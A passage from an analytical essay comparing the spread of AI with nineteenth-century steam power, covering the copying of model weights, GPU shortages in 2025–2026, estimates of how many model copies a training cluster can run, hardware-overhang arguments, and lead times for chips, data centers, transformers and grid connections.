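output = 2 × hardware × software / (hardware + software)

With one unit each of hardware and software, output is 1. With one unit of hardware and a hundred of software, output is 1.98, and no amount of software can raise it to 2. At an elasticity of zero, extra software would add nothing. Growiec and colleagues note that digital software "can be virtually costlessly copied", but that it can only expand to fill the available compute.

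A steam-powered mill and an AI service match up roughly as follows.

| What production needs | Steam-powered mill | AI service | Does copying the file provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | drawings of engines and looms | weights | yes |
| Trained skill | mechanics and operators | weights | yes, for the tasks the model can do |
| Machine | steam engine | GPUs and servers | no |
| Site | engine house and mill | data center | no |
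| Energy | coal | electricity | no |

Engine designs, like model weights, were nonrival, but a patent could stop people from using them. Similarly, a developer can keep its weights secret or attach license conditions to them, as Mistral does. Engine drawings were also of little use without someone who knew how to build and run the machine.

The American cotton industry got its start from one such person, Samuel Slater. In the late 1780s Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, bought spinning machines modeled on Arkwright's but could not get them to work properly. Britain had banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers, but Slater left anyway in 1789, having just finished an apprenticeship of more than six years at a cotton mill in Derbyshire. By the end of 1790 he had machines spinning for Brown's firm. Brown had lacked Slater's training, which another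 worker could acquire only over years.

English apprenticeships usually lasted seven years. If each skilled mechanic trained one apprentice at a time, the number of mechanics could at most double every seven years, and retirements would slow that growth. Steam horsepower took twice as long to double. This agrees with the other evidence that mechanics were scarce mainly in the early years and in places new to the trade. Copying mechanics would have helped Brown enormously, but it would have helped Lancashire less in 1850.

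A trained model's skills are stored in its weights. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its public preview and the release of its weights, and its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of working with a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Everyone who downloads the new weights gets the whole improvement. Mechanics, by contrast, each had to be trained separately.

A new model file also improves equipment already in place. An engine builder could sometimes fit better parts to an old engine, but he had to make the parts and visit the site. A data center can replace one model with a better one in minutes if the new model fits in memory.

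If models can learn to do the work of inventors, copying could matter more than this comparison with mechanics suggests. Inventors took decades to find more uses for steam and ways to burn less coal. Copies of a model that could do such work would add inventors without years of training for each. But the copies would all share the same blind spots, unlike a thousand mechanics trained in different workshops, and they would still have to build and test their engines.

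Copying a trained model does not supply robots for physical work. According to Forethought, people could run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after the design was perfected. The first claim assumes that somebody already has enough chips to run all those copies.

### Shortages of finished models

Developers often lack the capacity to meet demand for models they have finished training, because every running copy needs chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, only customers on its $200-a-month plan got it at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", and subscribers to the $20 plan had to wait about a week. In the same month, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from software developers for almost three weeks because it was short of servers.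 DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so other companies were already selling access to the same model from their own servers, but publishing the weights hadn't added any chips to the world's supply.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called Astra. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave it only to a handful of business customers while it added capacity. About a week after the launch, OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan, which put the most strain on its systems. Existing subscribers kept their access. The company had similarly paused sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023.

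Between those two pauses, OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, doubling every seven months or slightly longer. No stock of industrial machinery in nineteenth-century Britain grew nearly as fast for as long, yet demand for OpenAI's models still exceeded what its compute could serve.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows why to separate shortages from restrictions that more chips would not lift, because it was subject to both within six weeks. At the launch on June 9, 2026, the company limited the model for safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model would answer requests on some topics, such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards removed, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Days later the US government cut off users in other countries on national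 security grounds.

Hardware also limited access to Fable 5. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), the company planned from the start to remove the model from its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for each use, then restore it when it had enough capacity. The model returned to foreign users around the beginning of July. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported that subscribers were about to lose it again, this time by Anthropic's own decision. Anthropic then extended their access more than once. On July 20, Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reported that it had settled on including the model in its more expensive plans, at about half the normal usage limits. Customers on cheaper plans had to pay by use. Anthropic said demand had been unexpectedly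 high and that it had widened access as more capacity became available.

Developers also have commercial reasons to present their limits this way. Claiming "unprecedented demand" is good advertising. A company short of capacity for customers may be using many of its chips to train its next model, and it could also raise prices until demand matched supply. A pause in sign-ups shows only that OpenAI didn't have enough chips for everyone at the price it had chosen, not that it had no more chips.

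Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output at launch. Since another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, most of that price must go toward hardware, past and future research, and profit, but the price alone doesn't show how much goes to each. For comparison, renting DeepSeek's servers at $2 per GPU per hour would have cost about $0.50 per million tokens of output. Fable 5 may need much more hardware per token than DeepSeek's model did, and Anthropic may be able to charge more for a better model.

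Some limits on access to AI models have little to do with scarce hardware. In November 2026, customers using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 found they could reach their usage limits up to 40% sooner. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) traces the change to a mistake in how OpenAI had counted usage. Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks so that developers, security specialists and government authorities could test it, a delay that more servers would not have shortened.

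The clearest hardware shortages delayed access by weeks. GPT-4.5 reached ordinary subscribers in about a week, and Fable 5 had a settled place in Anthropic's subscription plans six weeks after its launch. Both companies already had many chips and were adding more. Usage limits and per-use charges lasted longer, so customers got access fairly soon but could not use the models as much as they wanted. Demand may also stop exceeding supply. Osmonbekov notes that some people worry an investment bubble could burst and leave too many data centers. In that case developers would have idle chips, and AI use would grow only as fast as customers found work for it, much as steam power did before 1830.

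## Whether copying makes the arrival of advanced AI abrupt

A shortage of chips delayed access to several finished models in 2025 and 2026, but the end of a training run frees many chips at once. A developer that used them all to run the new model could have thousands of copies working within hours. This is why some people expect advanced AI to arrive abruptly.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

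A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for each token (Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion). A model with N active parameters processes a token in about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust every weight, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND. In the time that training took, the same chips could generate about 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, regardless of the model's size.

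Suppose a cluster trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same cluster could then generate 60 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 7 million a second. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 139,000 copies at once.

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* works through the same calculation and adds that developers who use more training compute can also run more copies of the resulting model. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute. If training takes no longer, the larger cluster can run ten times as many copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects the clusters of about 2027 to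 run millions of instances.

The number is lower in practice because the chips also spend time reading the user's text and waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, gives figures in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs. It calibrated its estimates against 111 test runs of a near-identical model. The chips reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

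The table applies those figures to the example above. It assumes that training ran at 40% of the chips' rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| None (the simple rule) | 139,000 |
| 8,000 (general use) | about 25,000 |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | about 7,000 |
| 128,000 (long agent sessions) | about 600 |

The last two rows are probably too low. Epoch AI's estimate treats each request as new, while a real agent can keep much of its earlier text in memory. DeepSeek's published figures suggest a higher number for chat. At 400 conversations per server, the 4,000 GPUs that trained Mistral Large 4 could handle 200,000 conversations at about 21 tokens a second each, which is equivalent to 84,000 conversations at 50 tokens a second.

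Long reasoning reduces the number of tasks those copies can finish. Many models now write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the developer can at first put a new model to work on only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. *Scaling inference* finds it much less plausible that the maker of such a system would run several hundred million copies for a year each if they cost as much as OpenAI's o3 model did at its highest setting, about $3,000 a task.

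Reinforcement learning complicates the count differently. In this stage, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Another 100 days of it on the same cluster might double the training compute, but it adds no chips, so the cluster can still run only the same number of copies. The developer also already runs copies during training, because the model has to write out its attempts. When training ends, the developer can switch those copies from practice problems to useful work.

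Developers also have hardware besides the training cluster. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates that developers should use about as much compute to run models as to train them. A company that did so would already have a second fleet of about the same size serving its previous model. Giving both fleets to the new model would roughly double the number of copies the company was running, which is a big increase but much smaller than going from no copies to 139,000.

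### Whether software or hardware is the last obstacle

In a 2010 conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined whether to expect a hardware overhang, in which enough chips for many copies are already in place when the software arrives. They started from older forecasts that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg set out their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

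Suppose researchers know how to build an advanced AI system and are only waiting until they can afford enough compute. They build it as soon as they can, on one of the largest machines available, which leaves little compute for more copies. From then on, AI can expand only as fast as the supply of hardware.

If the last obstacle is software, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing idea. Once they find it, existing machines can immediately run many copies of the software, or fewer that are larger or faster. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early transition that grows at about the pace of hardware, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

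In 2010 the evidence seemed to favor the pessimists. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten years.

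Modern training weakens the first half of the argument. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that a system built at the limit of available hardware would leave little room for copies. But Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while running each instance takes only a few dozen. Even a project limited by hardware therefore ends with enough chips to run many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses this reasoning to predict that the hardware used to train the first human-level AI could run millions of instances.

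However, chips that could run many copies may already be in use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a large overhang before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. Much office work was already done on computers, where software could take it over. But most of this overhang was capacity to make AI chips, and turning that capacity into data centers took years. By May 2026, demand exceeded supply, and customers wanted even four-year-old chips.

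Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that little spare hardware remained. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough measures, was growing about tenfold. In Shulman and Sandberg's terms, AI in 2026 is closer to the hardware-limited case, although many chips doing less valuable work could still be switched to much better software if it appeared.

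Some people concluded from the overhang argument that AI should be developed quickly, so that the best systems always need most of the world's chips and no surplus builds up. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. The surge that would supposedly follow a pause also has little precedent. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no examples.

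### Replacing a slightly worse model

When chips are already busy, a new model's effect depends on how much better it is than the one it displaces. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this as its main reply to what it calls the "deployment scaling" argument. According to that argument, once developers have built one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities, they can soon have a huge number, so the world's total intelligence would jump.

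AI Impacts replies that nearly every product takes much more work to develop than to reproduce, especially software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one. Copying can therefore amplify a jump that happens for some other reason, but it's hard to see how it could create one.

Suppose the world's chips run n copies of an old model, each doing work worth v. Each copy of a new model needs the same hardware and does work worth 20% more. Replacing every old copy raises the total value from nv to 1.2nv, a gain of 20% regardless of the number of copies.

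AI Impacts gives the same answer to the argument from training clusters, which it calls "train vs. test". It allows that if human-level software appeared suddenly, it might spread very fast because it would be so much better than what existing hardware is doing. In that case the jump in software would come first, and copying would make it larger.

The reply is weakest where the old model can't do the job at all. If v is close to zero, a modest improvement that makes the work usable can multiply the total many times. AI Impacts also considers this possibility, with the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 meters a second. Gun makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be very expensive and value for money would hardly jump. That fits reasoning models like o3, which at first could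 solve harder problems only at a very high price. But prices can fall quickly afterwards, and developers may not foresee a threshold in time to spend more on reaching it.

AI Impacts also doubts that human ability is a single threshold, because people vary in skill and machines overtake them in some tasks long before they do in other tasks.

### What happened with the releases of 2025 and 2026

Recent releases mostly support AI Impacts. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini that month to 142.7 with o1 in December, 144.6 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and 147.1 with o3 in April. The largest of these steps, from o1-mini to o1, equaled about five months of average progress but took three. The scores have margins of error of a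 few points.

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was a larger change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The gain came from a new way of training and using models, and copying only spread it. The extra reasoning also made each answer more expensive to produce.

The clearest jump of 2026 was in hacking. In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AI Impacts had verified only around five cases, in any technology, of a single advance worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Seven months is far less than that, though ten years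 is a demanding threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI.

Mythos Preview's practical effect depended on what earlier models could already do. Those models could rarely turn a known flaw into an attack that ran the attacker's own code, while Mythos Preview often could, which looks like a real threshold. A threshold is less clear for finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw.

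AISI, the British government's AI security institute, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Wiblin cautions in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact.

New models can replace old ones quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studies daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models. After three releases in early 2025, use of the new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took no obvious use from rival models and seems to have attracted new use. Fradkin warns that OpenRouter's customers use it disproportionately for programming and role-play, and that the data exclude people who use apps such as ChatGPT directly.

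People who can't get the newest model usually have a close substitute. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

### When existing chips became more valuable

If crossing a threshold suddenly made copies much more useful, existing chips should also become more valuable, since the same hardware could do better-paid work. Something like this happened in early 2026, when coding agents became good enough for many programmers to hand them whole tasks.

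*Agentic Much?* (2026) tracked when 26,883 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, first showed signs of using such agents. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May. It slowed in the autumn, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading developers worried they had not secured enough compute, partly because demand had grown faster than they expected.

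SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip then several years old, rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected newer chips to push the price down.

Better agents explain only part of the increase. SemiAnalysis also mentions demand for AI images and video, newly raised investment money, and a steep rise in the price of memory chips that led some companies to delay buying servers. But rental prices understate the gain if users keep most of the benefit, and SemiAnalysis thinks AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost.

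Even so, 40% is tiny compared with the effect of fully replacing office workers. The earlier estimate that an eight-GPU server might replace 130 workers at $30 an hour implies work worth about $111 per GPU-hour. Those chips are faster than an H100, but even a quarter of that value would be almost twelve times the March rental price. Wages would fall as the copies multiplied, and the estimate depends on a very uncertain figure for the human brain. Still, nothing in the rental market of early 2026 suggests that models could fully replace office workers.

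The coding boom also shows what happens when AI reaches a capability threshold while the chips are already in use. Developers could copy their agents as often as they liked, but prices rose, providers tightened usage limits, and customers waited for new capacity. This is much closer to Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case than to their sudden jump.

### What remains of the case for a jump

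Copying greatly shortens the time between an improvement and its effects. Once power looms were clearly better than hand weaving, the number around Manchester still took about two years to double, because people had to build each one. A much better AI model could replace weaker models on existing chips within weeks. If a large jump in ability comes, its effects could therefore spread very quickly, with little of the warning that slow building gave in the nineteenth century.

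Whether to expect such a jump depends partly on whether many weak copies can do the work of a few good ones. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimates that the world could generate at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it could afford to train, far more than one token a second for every human AI researcher. If quantity can make up for quality, AI will be doing more research than people while each token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. Having many copies would then make AI's effects arrive earlier and more gradually.

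According to the essay itself, this fails if quantity can't make up for lower quality. In that case, people would keep doing most of the research until models became good enough, and then the models would overtake them by a huge margin.

AI research is where this is most likely to happen. A developer can run its own models on its own chips without finding customers, and the work needs few physical tools beyond computers. Running around the clock, 7,000 copies would work as many hours as 30,000 full-time employees. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better software could make existing chips far more capable without new factories.

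So far AI has sped up research without taking it over. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, though Globaia reports that METR warned the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Researchers had used many generations of weaker models by then, which fits a gradual arrival. But an abrupt change is still possible if the remaining human work is slowing the rest. A model that could do that work would remove the delay all at once, and its developer would already have the chips to run thousands of copies.

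## How long chips, data centers and power supplies take to build

A developer can switch chips that are already running to a better model within days. Adding chips takes longer, because they come from a long chain of factories and then need a building and a power supply. Some steps take weeks and others take years, although firms can work on many of them at the same time.

### Making the chips

The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, the thin discs of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML (2026) expects to make about 65 of its standard EUV model in 2026 and plans to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027. ASML's managers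 told investors that many new orders were for 2028, and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 or 2030.

The machines go into chip factories, which take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, built a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, fairly quickly. Mass production began in December 2024, 32 months after construction started in April 2022. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about a year longer, partly because skilled workers were scarce, though it also makes more advanced chips.

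Once a factory has room, a chip takes about four months to make. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor around 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipment, the company packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

Firms have expanded some of these steps much faster than others. Packaging was the scarcest step in late 2024. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became the main shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the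 lithography machines, at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

Assembling finished chips into servers usually takes only weeks, but a new server design can delay a whole site. When Nvidia had to redesign its GB200 systems, Core Scientific, which was building data centers for the cloud provider CoreWeave, had to change its building plans. Those changes, along with permits and bad weather, delayed its work in Denton, Texas.

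### Buildings and power

A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to construct, according to Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Developers also have to find land, customers, permits and power. It can take more than four years to get from buying the land to delivering the data center, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

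Knuhtsen and colleagues used satellite images to follow a project in New Jersey. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a 50-megawatt building in four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. The shell went up very fast, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the walls. The building took 10 or 11 months, which is still very quick for the industry.

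Knuhtsen and colleagues' example of a slow project is Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico planned by Oracle and the developer STACK. The campus was going to have its own gas power plants, but the state regulator found that their likely emissions were too close to a legal limit. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. New Mexico had already refused in March to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May a federal agency began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

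Every large data center also needs transformers, which lower the voltage of long-distance lines to levels the site can use. Manufacturers design the big ones to order, wind them with copper around a core of special steel, and test them for months. A shortage of one part can delay the whole unit, and some suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector inside the transformer. New transformer factories also take years to build. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

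Gas turbines can take even longer. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) describes how the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines before it had a signed customer or a final design. About two years later, in June 2026, Chevron agreed to sell their electricity to Microsoft. It expects first power in 2028, roughly four years after the order. Other buyers now pay the manufacturer, GE Vernova, to reserve production slots. In the first quarter of 2026, GE Vernova signed agreements for 21 gigawatts of gas equipment, 19 of them reservations and 2 firm orders.

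In the worst places, connecting to the grid is the slowest step. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Speculative requests lengthen the queues. By April 2026, the operator of the Texas grid was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the state's record demand. Most of those projects will probably never be built. Texas has since made applicants pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and show that they control a site, which has slowed new requests.

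| Step | Current lead time | How firms shorten or avoid the wait |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machine | about two years, judging from recent orders | less testing, and clean-room space moved from research to production |
| Chip factory | about three years | outbidding phone and PC makers for existing capacity |
| Chip from an existing factory | about four months | orders placed before the chips are needed |
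| Server | weeks | designs that fit existing buildings |
| Data center building | one to two years | prefabricated parts, converted warehouses |
| Large transformer | two to three years, up to four for the biggest | deposits, early orders, Chinese suppliers |
| Large gas turbine | about four years from order to first power in Chevron's case | reservations, fuel cells |
| Grid connection | seven to ten years in the worst cities | power plants on site, land that already has a connection |

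The steps overlap, so the total wait is closer to the longest step than to the sum. A company that orders its transformers before it starts digging can still finish in two years.

### Transformer waits and the "half of 2026" claim

A statistic often cited in 2026 was that large transformers take 128 to 144 weeks to arrive. Global Data Center Hub gave this as the current average in August 2026, but it comes from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie covering the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) put the wait for power transformers at 128 weeks, down from 138 in the previous quarter. The wait for generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, was 143.4 weeks, down from 147.7. Power Magazine gave the 143.4-week figure as 144.

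So the number was more than a year old, and waits had been getting shorter when Wood Mackenzie measured them. They were still much longer than before; Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. A data center that takes its power from the grid doesn't need a generator step-up transformer, but one with its own power plant does.

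More recent evidence is mixed. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* finds waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest, with a lot of new factory capacity due in 2026. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, which summarizes Rystad's work, says waits may already have peaked for some products and regions. But in May 2026, pv magazine quoted PwC analysts who put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years. These findings may all be right, since the average wait can fall while the largest units remain very hard to get.

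The other statistic, that half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled, goes back to Sightline Climate. In early 2026 it estimated that 30 to 50% of the capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open on time. Sightline had found 16 gigawatts due in 2026, of which only about 5 were under construction and the other 11 had only been announced. A data center that takes at least a year to build will not be finished by December if construction hasn't started by March. If all 11 gigawatts slipped, almost 70% of the capacity would be late, so Sightline's lower estimate implies that some of those projects will open on time.

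News coverage in April turned this into a claim about the United States, and some headlines dropped the lower end of the range. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) credited the estimate to a firm called Currence. The figures are the same as Sightline's, including the 777 projects tracked, so the article isn't independent support.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think the estimate is badly wrong. They say that just two of the largest cloud companies have more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and that Sightline's list is full of projects announced for publicity, which experienced analysts would never have expected in 2026. Their own forecast for North American data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but its point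 about the sample is a good one because announcing a data center costs almost nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that projects needing 241 gigawatts were in the pipeline at the end of 2025, with only a third under active development.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) also forecasts many delays, with only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one or two years arriving on time.

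Even the pessimistic estimates allow for fast growth. Goldman Sachs still expects American data centers to use more than twice as much power in 2027 as in 2025. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Late projects usually still open, and Sightline had found only nine cancellations by February.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

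The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is weak.

Those are sales of new chips, and the installed stock can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the stock was 1 unit at the start of that year, it was 3 at the end, so firms added 2. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, they will add 5 and end the year with 8. Ignoring chips that wear out, that is about 2.7-fold growth in a year, or a doubling every eight or nine months.

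Most of this growth has come from making more chips. Epoch AI's sales database gives both the number of AI chips and their combined power, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. In the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia and Google accounted for about 660,000 AI chips, equivalent to 394,000 H100s. A year later they accounted for 1.62 million, equivalent to 1.02 million H100s. The number of chips had grown 2.5-fold, while the average chip was only about 5% more powerful.

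Better chips contribute more to growth in computing power when manufacturers introduce a new generation. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65%, but the chips' total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

Electricity use gives another way to separate the two. OpenAI's data center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, so it got about a third more computing per watt every year. If that holds for the industry, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the power used by AI hardware grows almost 1.9-fold a year, doubling in a little over 13 months.

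For some work, chips have improved more than their raw calculating speed suggests. AI agents, for example, also need fast memory and fast links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw calculating capacity.

Even the slower measures show faster growth than the steam engine ever had. The stock of AI compute is doubling almost twenty times as fast as British steam power did. The gap is much smaller for the fastest-growing industrial cases, since the railways of the 1830s doubled every two and a half years and Manchester's power looms in about two. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the power demand of all American data centers, including those that don't run AI, will grow from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, a doubling time of 22 months, about the same as Manchester's looms. But the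 data centers are starting from a much larger base, since 31 gigawatts is roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors and Manchester started with only about 2,000 looms.

### How growth outpaces the factories

The stock of chips is doubling in less than a year, although a data center takes one or two years to build and a chip factory takes about three. Data centers can keep up because builders work on many at once. A third of the 241-gigawatt pipeline, about 80 gigawatts, is under active development. Goldman Sachs expects American demand to grow by 35 gigawatts in two years, so less than half of the capacity under development would have to be finished on time to meet that growth.

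Ordering equipment early helps reduce delays, but someone must be willing to pay before knowing how strong demand will be. Chevron ordered turbines before it had a customer, and the big cloud companies now order transformers while they are still deciding what to build. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold their place in line.

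AI companies have increased the supply of chips by taking over factories that were making other things. Building many new factories at once can't explain the growth. If a factory takes three years to build and the number of AI chips has to double every year, then by the formula for steady growth given earlier, the industry would always need seven times its current AI chipmaking capacity under construction. No chipmaker is building on anything like that scale.

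The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor capacity in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. AI chips earn so much money that their designers could outbid other customers for wafers instead of waiting for a new factory.

Something similar happened with memory after the United States tightened its export controls in December 2024. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers that month. The restrictions closed off most of this market while American demand was rising quickly, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all of the world's supply.

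These reserves are running out at different times. Packaging had almost no spare capacity in late 2024, but TSMC could expand it quickly. High-bandwidth memory ran short in 2025, and The Decoder reports that making it takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes high-bandwidth memory as a binding constraint and notes that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory, which means much of any added supply has to come from them.

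For processors, the reserve may last until about 2027. Most new AI chips use a TSMC process called N3, and The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI will use around 86% of N3 capacity by then. That share is not directly comparable with the 11% figure, which covers several chip processes. Still, going from 11% to 86% takes roughly three doublings, or a little over two years if the number of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. SemiAnalysis considers processor and memory factories already the main limit, ahead of electricity, and expects TSMC to remain short of capacity for at least two more years.

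After that, growth will depend much more on new factories and their machines. ASML's plan to make 30% more EUV machines in 2027 gives some idea of the pace. If the number of AI chips grew by 30% a year and each became a third more powerful, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year and double every 15 months. This is only an illustration, since chipmakers can also get more wafers from their existing machines, and ASML is considering another 30% increase for 2028. Doubling every 15 months would be a clear slowdown, but still twice as fast as the railways grew in the 1830s.

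### AI investment and the railways of the 1840s

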